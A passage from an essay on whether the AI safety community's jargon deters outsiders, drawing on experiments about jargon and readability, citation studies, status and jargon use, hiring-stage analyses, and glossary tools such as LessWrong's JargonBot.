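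Ordinary English can also be a barrier for non-native speakers. A lecturer who teaches effective altruism said that students with English as a second language struggle to follow videos of the movement's talks because the speakers talk in a fast, clipped way. In the same discussions, someone asked native speakers to write more simply, and a reader pointed out that the request itself used "inhibit" and "subtlety". One non-native speaker complained that everyday discussions on the forum read like academic papers. Another, who had been mediocre at English at school, liked the nuanced style and feared that simplifying it would make the forum more like Twitter.

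Everyone in these discussions could write well enough in English to take part. People who found the language too hard probably said nothing, so we don't know how many there are.

### Do definitions help?

The best evidence that jargon puts people off comes from *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019). In this Ohio State University study, 650 American adults recruited online read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Half of them, chosen at random, read versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, and the rest read the same information in simpler words. In an example from Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020), the surgical robot worked through "motion scaling and tremor reduction" in one version, while in the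 other its programming made its movements "more precise and less shaky".

Participants rated how easy the paragraphs were to read on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without, a fairly large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. People who found the reading harder also resisted the message more, saw the technologies as riskier and supported them less. Bullock and colleagues estimated that jargon had small effects on these attitudes by making the text harder to read, raising resistance by about a fifth of a point and perceived risk by about a tenth, and lowering support by slightly less than a tenth. They measured everything in one sitting, so they couldn't be sure that difficulty caused the change in attitudes.

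Half of the participants could also hover over an underlined term to see its definition, but this made no detectable difference to how easy they found the reading.

*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020) reports other answers from the same 650 people. Those who had read jargon identified less with the scientific community, which was associated with less interest in science and a weaker sense of having understood. They were also less likely to think they were good at science or qualified to discuss it. Defining the terms again made no difference. Hillary Shulman, the lead author, thinks readers take specialised words as a sign that they don't belong, and have already decided the text is for someone else by the time they see a definition.

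If the same is true in AI safety, explaining each term on first use and providing a glossary, as LessWrong does, will both help less than people expect. But this result calls for some caution, because participants had to choose to look at the definitions and some may not have. One statement on the scale for ease of reading was that a lot of the terms felt familiar, and a definition can't make a new word feel familiar. Bullock and colleagues also didn't measure comprehension, so the definitions could have helped people understand the text without making it feel easier. Both papers used the same participants, so they count as one experiment.

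The participants also differ from job applicants. The researchers paid them to read about subjects they hadn't chosen, and nothing depended on whether they understood. An applicant has usually chosen the subject and will put up with some difficulty.

In *Don't dumb it down*, Shulman and Bullock (2020) tested whether motivation changes how jargon affects readers. Between 24 March and 4 April 2020, as most American states were entering lockdown, they asked 393 people online to read about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy, with or without jargon. On a seven-point scale, jargon made the emergency policy text 0.74 points harder to read and the flood text 0.47 points harder. It had no detectable effect on how hard the COVID-19 text was to read, and it didn't make that text less persuasive. Shulman and Bullock concluded that people who badly want information will work through difficult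 words to get it.

They didn't measure motivation directly, though, and the difference between the flood and COVID-19 texts in how much jargon affected ease of reading fell just short of statistical significance. By late March 2020 people had been hearing terms about the virus on the news every day, so the words may simply have become familiar. Under either explanation, jargon should bother a person less once they care about AI safety and spend time around people who discuss it.

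So the vocabulary probably does most of its damage before anyone applies. A student at her first campus meeting is like the people who read about floods. So is the tester from Manchester if he is mildly curious and comes across a job advert that asks for "strong models of takeoff dynamics". He may close the page, and the employer will never know he saw it. Shulman drew a similar line in Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests*, where she said that jargon can help professionals communicate precisely with one another but can do damage with the public and with students who haven't learned it yet.

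In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) tested the worries that plain writing makes an author look less expert or leaves readers overconfident about how much they understand. Among 1,192 participants, they found no harmful effect of avoiding jargon, and readers thought that authors who avoided it had more integrity and goodwill. An organisation that writes its adverts and introductory courses in plain English would probably lose very little.

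Within a team, though, jargon can help. Reagans, Burt and Liu (2026), in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance*, studied newly formed teams that had to identify symbols together, and argue that the shorthand each team developed reduced ambiguity and misunderstandings. Team members knew what every word meant because they had invented the terms together. A new recruit to an AI safety group has to learn words that others settled on years ago, although a few weeks in the office may be enough.

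### Jargon and citations

Researchers have also studied whether jargon puts off readers of scientific papers. In *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) examined 21,486 articles about caves, a subject studied by biologists, geologists, archaeologists and others with different vocabularies. Articles with a higher proportion of jargon in the title and abstract had fewer citations. According to *Jargon in Science*, a newspaper report on the study, no article with more than 450 citations had jargon in its title.

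Despite the paper's title, this is a correlation. An article full of special terms may be on a narrow subject, such as one species of blind beetle, and would have few readers however it was written. Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Jargon in Science* describes a study by David Markowitz, a psychologist of language, who analysed nearly 20,000 funding proposals to the American National Science Foundation. Those with fewer common words in the abstract tended to win more money. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* (2015) compared standard writing advice with citation counts. For about half of the advice, including the advice to be brief and clear, abstracts that followed it had fewer citations. But *Title, abstract and keywords* (2024), a guide for researchers, cites a more recent meta-analysis which found that papers with hard-to-read abstracts are cited less.

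These studies tell us less about job applicants than other research on jargon does, because someone who doesn't cite a paper hasn't necessarily been put off the field. They are more relevant to whether outsiders read safety research. A machine-learning professor decides from a title and an abstract whether to keep reading. If the terms come from LessWrong, she may well pick another paper, and then improving the quality of safety papers won't help recruit her.

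### Who uses the most jargon

In nine studies, Brown, Anicich and Galinsky (2020, *Compensatory conspicuous communication*) found that people with low status tended to use more jargon. In one of them, an analysis of 64,000 dissertations, those from lower-status universities had more jargon in their titles. An interviewer might therefore be wrong to assume that the applicant who uses the most jargon is the most established in the field.

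In one of the experiments described in *People use jargon to make up for their low standing in a group* (Warren, 2020), business students entered a competition for start-up ideas and chose between two descriptions of the same company. One promised to "obtain a first mover advantage", and the other said much the same in ordinary words. Of the students who thought they were competing against graduates who had already founded companies, 41% chose the version with jargon, compared with 29% of those who thought their rivals were undergraduates.

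In another experiment, pairs of people chatted online while one of them played an academic presenting research on how primates walk. Those playing a little-respected researcher at a small college used more jargon than those playing a well-regarded one at an Ivy League university. Another group chose between titles for a talk and explained their choices. People in the low-status role thought more about how the audience would judge them, which seems to explain their preference for jargon.

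Galinsky, Brown and Anicich later found the same pattern in the titles of conference posters (*Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently Predict Compensatory Jargon Use*, 2024). Academics used more jargon if their institution had lower status, and also if they ranked lower among their co-authors.

These results probably apply to job applicants better than those of the reading experiments do, because they come from people who wanted to impress someone. Applicants to AI safety organisations are new to a small field, and each interview matters a lot to them. They may say "updated" because they are nervous, while a senior researcher interviewing them says "I changed my mind" without a thought. An interviewer who takes "updated" as a sign of careful reasoning is then partly rewarding anxiety.

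Warren notes that it isn't known whether this works for the applicant. Columbia Business School quotes Zachariah Brown, then a doctoral student there, as saying that the group's other research found audiences more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when a low-status person used them. If so, newcomers feel more pressure to use the vocabulary but get less credit when they do.

### Three ways to lose the same applicant

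Suppose the tester from Manchester doesn't get an AI safety job that he could have done well. The vocabulary could have kept him out in three ways. He might not have understood a question because of a term in it. He might have understood everything but withdrawn because he felt the place was for other people. Or he might have understood, felt welcome and given good answers, but an interviewer marked them down because they didn't sound like a colleague's.

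In each case, the employer sees few outsiders get jobs. Records from each stage of hiring would help tell the causes apart. The figures in the table below are invented. They assume that 1,000 insiders and 1,000 outsiders of equal ability see an advert, and that assessors mark a written test for correctness, ignoring style.

| Group | Apply | Pass the written test | Get an offer after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
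| Insiders | 400 | 200 | 40 |
| Outsiders, if they can't follow the terms | 400 | 100 | 20 |
| Outsiders, if they feel unwelcome | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Outsiders, if interviewers judge fluency | 400 | 200 | 20 |

In all three cases outsiders get half as many offers, but they fall behind at different stages, and each case needs a different remedy. A glossary or a test in plain English would help people who can't follow the vocabulary. If the Ohio State results about definitions are right, neither would do much for people who felt unwelcome, and the employer would have to rewrite the advert instead. None of these changes would help if the interviewers were the problem.

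Real records would be harder to interpret because people who never apply don't appear in them, so an employer would need to know who saw the advert. It could show a random half of visitors to its website an advert with the community's terms and the other half one without them, then count how many outsiders apply from each group. It could also give a random half of the applicants a version of the written test with every term replaced by a plain phrase. If outsiders did better on the plain version and insiders did equally well on both, the terms had been lowering outsiders' scores.

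A drop at the interview could also mean that the outsiders had thought less about AI risk, which would be a fair reason to prefer someone else. To find out, the employer could take real answers, with the applicants' permission, and rewrite each in two versions with the same content. One would say "my crux is whether testers can detect deception, and I've updated towards thinking they can't". The other would say "it depends on whether testers can detect deception, and I now think that's less likely than I did before". Each assessor would see one version of an answer without knowing about the other.

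This study wouldn't need many people. If assessors passed 50% of the answers with jargon and 40% of the plain ones, it would need about 400 ratings of each version by the usual rule for sample sizes (16 × 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 396). Forty assessors could each rate twenty answers, though the study might need more ratings because each assessor's would tend to be alike. The result would be useful even if assessors rated both versions equally, because critics would then have to look for the barrier elsewhere.

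Employers could also look at how people perform once they have the job. If interviewers hold outsiders to a higher standard, the outsiders who get through should do better on average than the insiders. A small organisation hires too few people to detect this difference, but the fellowships train enough. MATS already counts how many applicants reach each stage. If it also asked them how they learned about AI safety, it could compare how the groups do at each stage and a year after the fellowship ends.

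None of these methods would cover jobs that employers fill privately. If gergo and Barnes are right, those jobs include up to half of all paid roles and most of the senior ones, where experienced outsiders would be most useful. To study these jobs, someone would have to ask hiring managers whom they considered, how they knew each person, and whether any candidate came from outside the community.

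## Can the habits survive without the words as the field grows?

A shared term takes little effort to maintain in a group whose members stay for decades, because each person learns it once and then uses it for years. But this year's AI safety training fellowships expected to graduate about twice as many people as the whole field employed in autumn 2025, so many conversations will include someone who is still learning the vocabulary. Each term therefore takes more effort to keep in use, and it becomes more important to know whether newcomers can pick up the habits in some other way.

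### When a term pays for itself

A term saves time when people who know it talk to each other. It costs time when someone has to learn it or gets it wrong. Over a year, it pays for itself if:

uses × time saved per use > newcomers × time to learn it + misunderstandings × time lost on each

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people already know a term. Each of them uses it 120 times a year and saves ten seconds each time, or twenty minutes a year. A newcomer spends half an hour learning it and loses fifteen minutes to each of four mistakes. On average she can use it properly halfway through her first year, so she saves ten minutes that year.

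| | Slow-growing group | Fast-growing group |
|---|---|---|
| People who already know the term | 300 | 300 |
| Newcomers this year | 30 | 300 |
| Time saved | 105 hours | 150 hours |
| Time spent learning | 15 hours | 150 hours |
| Time lost to misunderstandings | 30 hours | 300 hours |
| Result | 60 hours gained | 300 hours lost |

With these numbers, the term pays for itself in a given year only if the group grows by less than 25%.

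Teaching newcomers the term could lose time this year and still save time overall. It takes ninety minutes per newcomer and then saves ten minutes in her first year and twenty in every later one, so the time is recovered by the end of her fifth year. If she stays for ten years, teaching her the term was worthwhile however fast the group was growing, but if she leaves after two, the others would have done better to talk to her in plain English. Many of this year's fellowship graduates will not find jobs in the field, so how long newcomers stay matters a lot.

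The result also depends on how much time a term saves. "Instrumental convergence" replaces a sentence about systems with different goals pursuing the same means. "Crux" replaces only "what would change your mind?", which saves perhaps two seconds per use, or four minutes a year for someone who uses it 120 times. One fifteen-minute misunderstanding would cancel nearly four years of those savings.

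Defenders of "crux" would say that this calculation misses the point, because the word gets people to ask a question they would otherwise never ask. If one use in a hundred ended an argument that would have lasted another half an hour, each regular user would save thirty-six minutes a year. If the ten-second term did this too, it would save more time than it took up at growth rates of up to about 90%.

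Critics would say this also leaves out the people the vocabulary puts off. If it puts off one capable person who would have worked 1,600 hours a year in the field, that loss is more than five times the fast-growing group's deficit. Nobody has measured how many people the words put off or how often they prompt a useful question, but I suspect both matter more than the seconds.

 

### Who keeps up when a community's language changes

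A field that wants to change its vocabulary also has to persuade the people who already use it. Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and four colleagues studied how this works in *No Country for Old Members* (2013), using years of posts from two websites where people review beer. For each month they built a statistical model of the language on the site, then measured how surprising each new review was according to that model. The usual measure is cross-entropy:

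surprise per word = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(wᵢ)

N is the number of words in the review, and p(wᵢ) is the probability the month's model gives word i. A word with a 1 in 4 chance adds 2 to the sum, and a word with a 1 in 64 chance adds 6. A reviewer who kept writing "aroma" after almost everyone else had switched to "smell" would therefore score higher.

At first, members adapted to the community's language and took up its new terms. Later they stopped adapting, while the language kept changing. According to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a lexicographer's blog post about the study, people typically stopped a third of the way through their time on the site, whether they stayed one year or ten. They kept the terms that they and their "generation" had coined.

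If AI safety works the same way, people who learned to say "update" ten years ago will mostly keep saying it, and any new vocabulary will have to come from newcomers. But it may not. *All Who Wander* (2015) applied a similar measure to people who post in many communities and found no such drift. When the measure included common content words, users kept getting closer to each community's language for as long as they stayed. Many safety researchers also belong to a university department, a company or a machine-learning subfield, so they may be more like these users than like the beer reviewers.

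The same study found that people who were about to leave a community imitated its language better than people who stayed. If that holds for AI safety, an interviewer who takes fluency as a sign of commitment may favor candidates who are more likely to leave.

Age may not be much of an obstacle to adopting new usage. Ball's *Why we need to be more chill about language change* describes a McGill-led study of more than 100 words whose meanings changed in speeches to the US Congress between 1873 and 2010. The researchers followed individual politicians over their careers and found that older speakers mostly took up the new meanings too, usually a few years after younger ones.

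All of these studies are about words. A beer reviewer who stops learning the site's slang doesn't become worse at tasting beer, and someone who stops saying "calibration" may be just as careful about how sure they are.

### What newcomers learn now

LessWrong sends new users to the Highlights, but people who want to work on alignment can take a different route, even on the forum. By April 2026, LessWrong's *AI Alignment Intro Materials* page listed about seventy posts for people who already think AI risk is a problem and want to learn more. None of them was an essay from the Sequences. They included a short course from Google DeepMind's alignment team, a Berkeley course on the safety of language models and a beginner's guide to testing models. The page is a collection of tagged posts rather than a syllabus, and some of the other entries are obscure.

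The best-known training programmes don't require the Sequences either. ARENA, a London bootcamp for aspiring alignment engineers, teaches mostly through coding. Students build small neural networks, look for the parts that produce a particular behaviour, and write tests for language models. Many exercises have automatic checks, so a student who is sure that her code works finds out within seconds if it doesn't. This probably improves her calibration more than an essay about overconfidence would, though possibly only when she is judging code.

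MATS, which gives no credit for having read LessWrong, has asked its fellows to write research plans that explain which danger they are working on and how their project would reduce it. The rest of what they learn depends largely on their mentor. BlueDot's courses have mostly combined set readings with small-group discussions, and the teaching depends on the person running the group.

Newcomers to any of these programmes may pick up "update" and "crux" from each other, even if the words aren't in the syllabus. They may also pick up bad habits. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, an EA Forum post first drafted in December 2022, describes reading groups in which people go along with the text or with whoever is leading the discussion. ("Epistemics" is the community's word for how people form their beliefs.) Some participants skim the readings and leave believing the conclusions,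 and others believe them despite noticing that they are confused. Organisers can make this worse by using arguments that are persuasive but flawed, or by telling people how many researchers fear a catastrophe without mentioning how widely experts disagree.

The author suggests several remedies, and nearly all of them work without any special vocabulary:

- read the text during the meeting, so that everyone has actually read it
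- start the discussion by asking someone to summarise the argument
- check whether participants can make a strong case for and against it
- invite disagreement, but push back on bad ideas
- don't hold conversations in order to persuade people

A group leader who asks "Who can give us the best reason to think this article is wrong?" is asking for a steelman, and a student can answer without knowing the word. The author also suggests rationality workshops, but only if they help people reason and don't just get them to take unconventional ideas seriously.

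The post also gives reasons why this might not matter. People may be able to do useful work without their own detailed view of why AI is dangerous, and some who examine the arguments closely may end up confused and do nothing. The author has no data on whether the remedies work. A habit that depends on the group leader may also stop when the course ends, whereas students who learned a word for it can keep asking each other the same questions. A course could test whether the habit lasts by recording a discussion among former students three months later and counting how often anyone asks, in any words, what would change someone's mind.

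Written templates can also keep a habit going. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published a guide to what he called reasoning transparency. He advised writers to start with a summary of their main conclusions, say which considerations matter most to those conclusions, and state how confident they are in each major claim and why. The name is jargon, but an editor can ask for all of this in plain English. Forecasting exercises don't depend on the vocabulary either, because people can write down a probability and later see their score without having a word for what they are doing. The one-hour lesson in the Good Judgment Project improved the forecasts of volunteers from outside the community.

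### A reading list from outside the community

In April 2026 a blogger proposed a new set of texts in *If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training*. The blogger found "epistemic hygiene", meaning careful habits of belief, "painfully lacking" from existing lists, and favoured works from outside the AI safety community. The main choice for teaching these habits was Carl Sagan's *The Demon-Haunted World*, but the blogger thought that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 paper on judgement under uncertainty, Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* or Richard Feynman's talk *Cargo Cult Science* would do just as well.

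Feynman's talk shows how much a newcomer can learn without the Sequences. He describes how Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron and got a number that was slightly too low. Later physicists published values that crept upwards instead of going straight to the right one. Feynman says that when they got a number far above Millikan's, they looked for a mistake until they found one, and when they got a number close to his, they didn't look so hard. The Sequences essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* covers the same fault. A newcomer can read Feynman's version in about 15 minutes, and a physicist has probably read it already.

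One talk may not be able to replace fifty essays. Feynman tells scientists to go out of their way to report anything that might make their result wrong, but he doesn't explain how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. Tetlock and Kahneman cover more of that, at greater length. The blogger also recommends using a leading AI model for about twenty hours on real work and logging every surprising response. This is good practice in noticing when your expectations fail, and it also teaches something about AI.

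This is one person's list, and the blogger's own language suggests that the dialect is hard to give up. The post opens with an "epistemic status", a LessWrong convention for telling readers how seriously to take what follows, and later discusses "inadequate equilibria", a phrase associated with Yudkowsky. It also recommends *Seeing Like a State*, which Sheon Han had named as part of the rationalists' shadow canon.

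### Glossaries and AI explanations

If newcomers could learn a term in seconds, the field would have less reason to give it up. A new LessWrong user once asked, *is there a big dictionary somewhere with all your jargon*? A staff member replied that they were building a tool that might be a "game changer". Others were warier. One fairly new user had found it useful to follow links from post to post, because this kept them learning when they might otherwise have started arguing. Another warned people not to assume they understood a concept after reading a quick explanation.

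The staff launched the tool in 2024 and described it in *JargonBot Beta Test*. When an established author saved a draft, a language model picked out terms that readers might not know and drafted explanations of them. By default, readers saw only the explanations that the author had approved. They could choose to see the rest, with a warning that they were enabling "AI slop". Readers could hover over a term to see its explanation, which was labelled as written by AI, by a person or by both.

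Some staff didn't see the need for the tool, since they already asked a chatbot about unfamiliar words. The developer who announced it thought there was a big difference between a lookup that takes five or ten seconds and one that takes a single second, because people will do the faster one without losing their place. Jargon slowed insiders down too, since the same developer sometimes needed five to ten hours to understand an important technical post.

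JargonBot had two weaknesses for newcomers. Its developers had tuned it to skip basic words such as "bayesian", because explaining them would annoy regular readers, so it left out much of the vocabulary this dispute is about. They hoped a later version would adjust to each reader. Some of its definitions were also poor. It explained "Bayesian reinforcement learning" as an approach that combines Bayesian inference with reinforcement learning, and one reader complained of learning from its definition of "ultracontribution" what the thing was supposed to be, but not what it was. The Ohio State experiment suggests that even good definitions may not help much.

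Soon after the launch, the developers stopped the tool from running automatically on drafts, because they realised some people kept private writing there and might not want it sent to an AI company. They don't seem to have given the tool much attention since. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, named its three biggest coding projects on the site in 2025 as a rebuild of the underlying software, better moderation tools and a new front-page feed. It isn't clear whether many authors still use the glossary.

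Chatbots already make explanations easy to get, and the earlier example shows how much that might help. If an AI cut the time to learn the term from thirty minutes to five but newcomers misunderstood it just as often, the term would be worth using up to a growth rate of about 36%, compared with 25% before. If the AI also prevented half of the misunderstandings, the limit would rise to 80%. So most of the benefit depends on whether people understand the term after reading the explanation, which is what the sceptic in the LessWrong thread doubted.

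Conversation is harder, because people have to interrupt to ask. Song, Au and colleagues note in *ParseJargon* that listeners rarely do, partly because asking distracts them and partly because of how it looks. Their system explains terms during online meetings and adapts to each listener's background. In a controlled study, listeners understood more and were more engaged with these tailored explanations than when everyone got the same definitions, which can overwhelm people with things they already know. A newcomer could use such a system without anyone noticing, but it would help her less with a word like "update" if neither she nor the system realised the speaker was using it in a special sense.

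AI has also made it easy to use the vocabulary without the habits. In March 2026, LessWrong's staff told authors to put AI-written text in labelled blocks, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. They want posts to reflect what their authors believe, and they don't want an author who is asked why they are so confident of a claim to have to answer that they didn't write it. In the discussion, a staff member said that "I was surprised by X" means nothing if a model made it up. The same is true of "I've updated". Plain English doesn't solve this, since a model can just as easily write "I changed my mind", but a reader can still ask what the author thought before and why they changed their mind.

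### Terms that reach politics and the press

Some of the field's technical terms have spread widely. Lightcone quotes Matt Clifford, who helped to prepare the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety, on his visit to China. He was struck that people there categorised the risks much as a LessWrong post would, and that researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI talked about "autonomous replication" and "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). He didn't know how much of this came from the forum and thought that unofficial talks between experts may have contributed. Lightcone was raising money when it quoted him, and CBRN is an old military abbreviation. Still, his account suggests that technical terms can help officials from different countries start from the same list of dangers, though he doesn't mention hearing rationalist terms for reasoning, such as "crux".

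A term can also lose its meaning as it spreads. The clearest example from 2026 is "alignment", which has two meanings. A politician who hears that alignment is going well could reasonably conclude that the problem of making superhuman AI safe is nearly solved.

"P(doom)", the chance that AI ends in disaster, causes a similar problem now that interviewers ask public figures for theirs. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone by 2040, an 8% chance of doing so by 2100, and a 20% chance of either killing everyone or permanently taking control from people by 2100. She could honestly give any of the three as her P(doom). If she says 20% and a colleague with the same views says 3%, a newspaper may report that experts are divided. LessWrong's page on terminology lists a January 2024 post called *Stop talking about p(doom)* and a May 2024 post on the need for a better term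 than "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which had become too vague.

Specialized terms also save less time in public use. A researcher may use a term hundreds of times, but a newspaper reader might meet "p(doom)" twice a year, too rarely to save even the five minutes spent learning what it means. Journalists also have little room for definitions, so they tend to report the number without explaining it.

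### Research, training and public writing

Researchers lose more precision by giving up technical terms than by giving up conversational ones. A paper on instrumental convergence can define the term once and use it throughout, since most of its readers will need the idea again. The title and abstract can still explain the idea in plain words for readers outside the field. A team that has worked together for three years can also keep using conversational words such as "crux" without harming anyone, as long as it stops when a new colleague arrives.

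Training is more difficult, because the students are newcomers who may have to read old LessWrong posts later. A sensible compromise is to teach the habit first and the name afterwards. A teacher could ask everyone to write down how likely they think it is that a particular safety test will catch a faulty model, then show them some evidence and have them write a new number. After the students compare how much their estimates changed, the teacher can add that people in the field call this "updating". This takes ten seconds and gives the students a word they can use to prompt each other. The device tester from Manchester, who has been doing this for ten years, would learn what the field calls it.

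The public loses almost nothing if writers drop the vocabulary, since most readers never knew the precise definitions. "I think there is an 8% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100" is longer than a p(doom) but more exact. Officials who put "alignment" into a rule or a contract will have to write a definition that makes sense to people who haven't read LessWrong.

Habits can survive without this vocabulary where something else reminds people to practise them. By the 1970s, American weather forecasters were giving very well-calibrated chances of rain without it, because they found out the next day whether it had rained. Engineers in AI safety get similar feedback when their code fails. People who estimate the chance of a catastrophe in 2050 won't have their forecasts scored in time to improve them. They depend much more on colleagues who ask how sure they are and what would change their mind,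 so a field that drops the words should make sure people still ask those questions.
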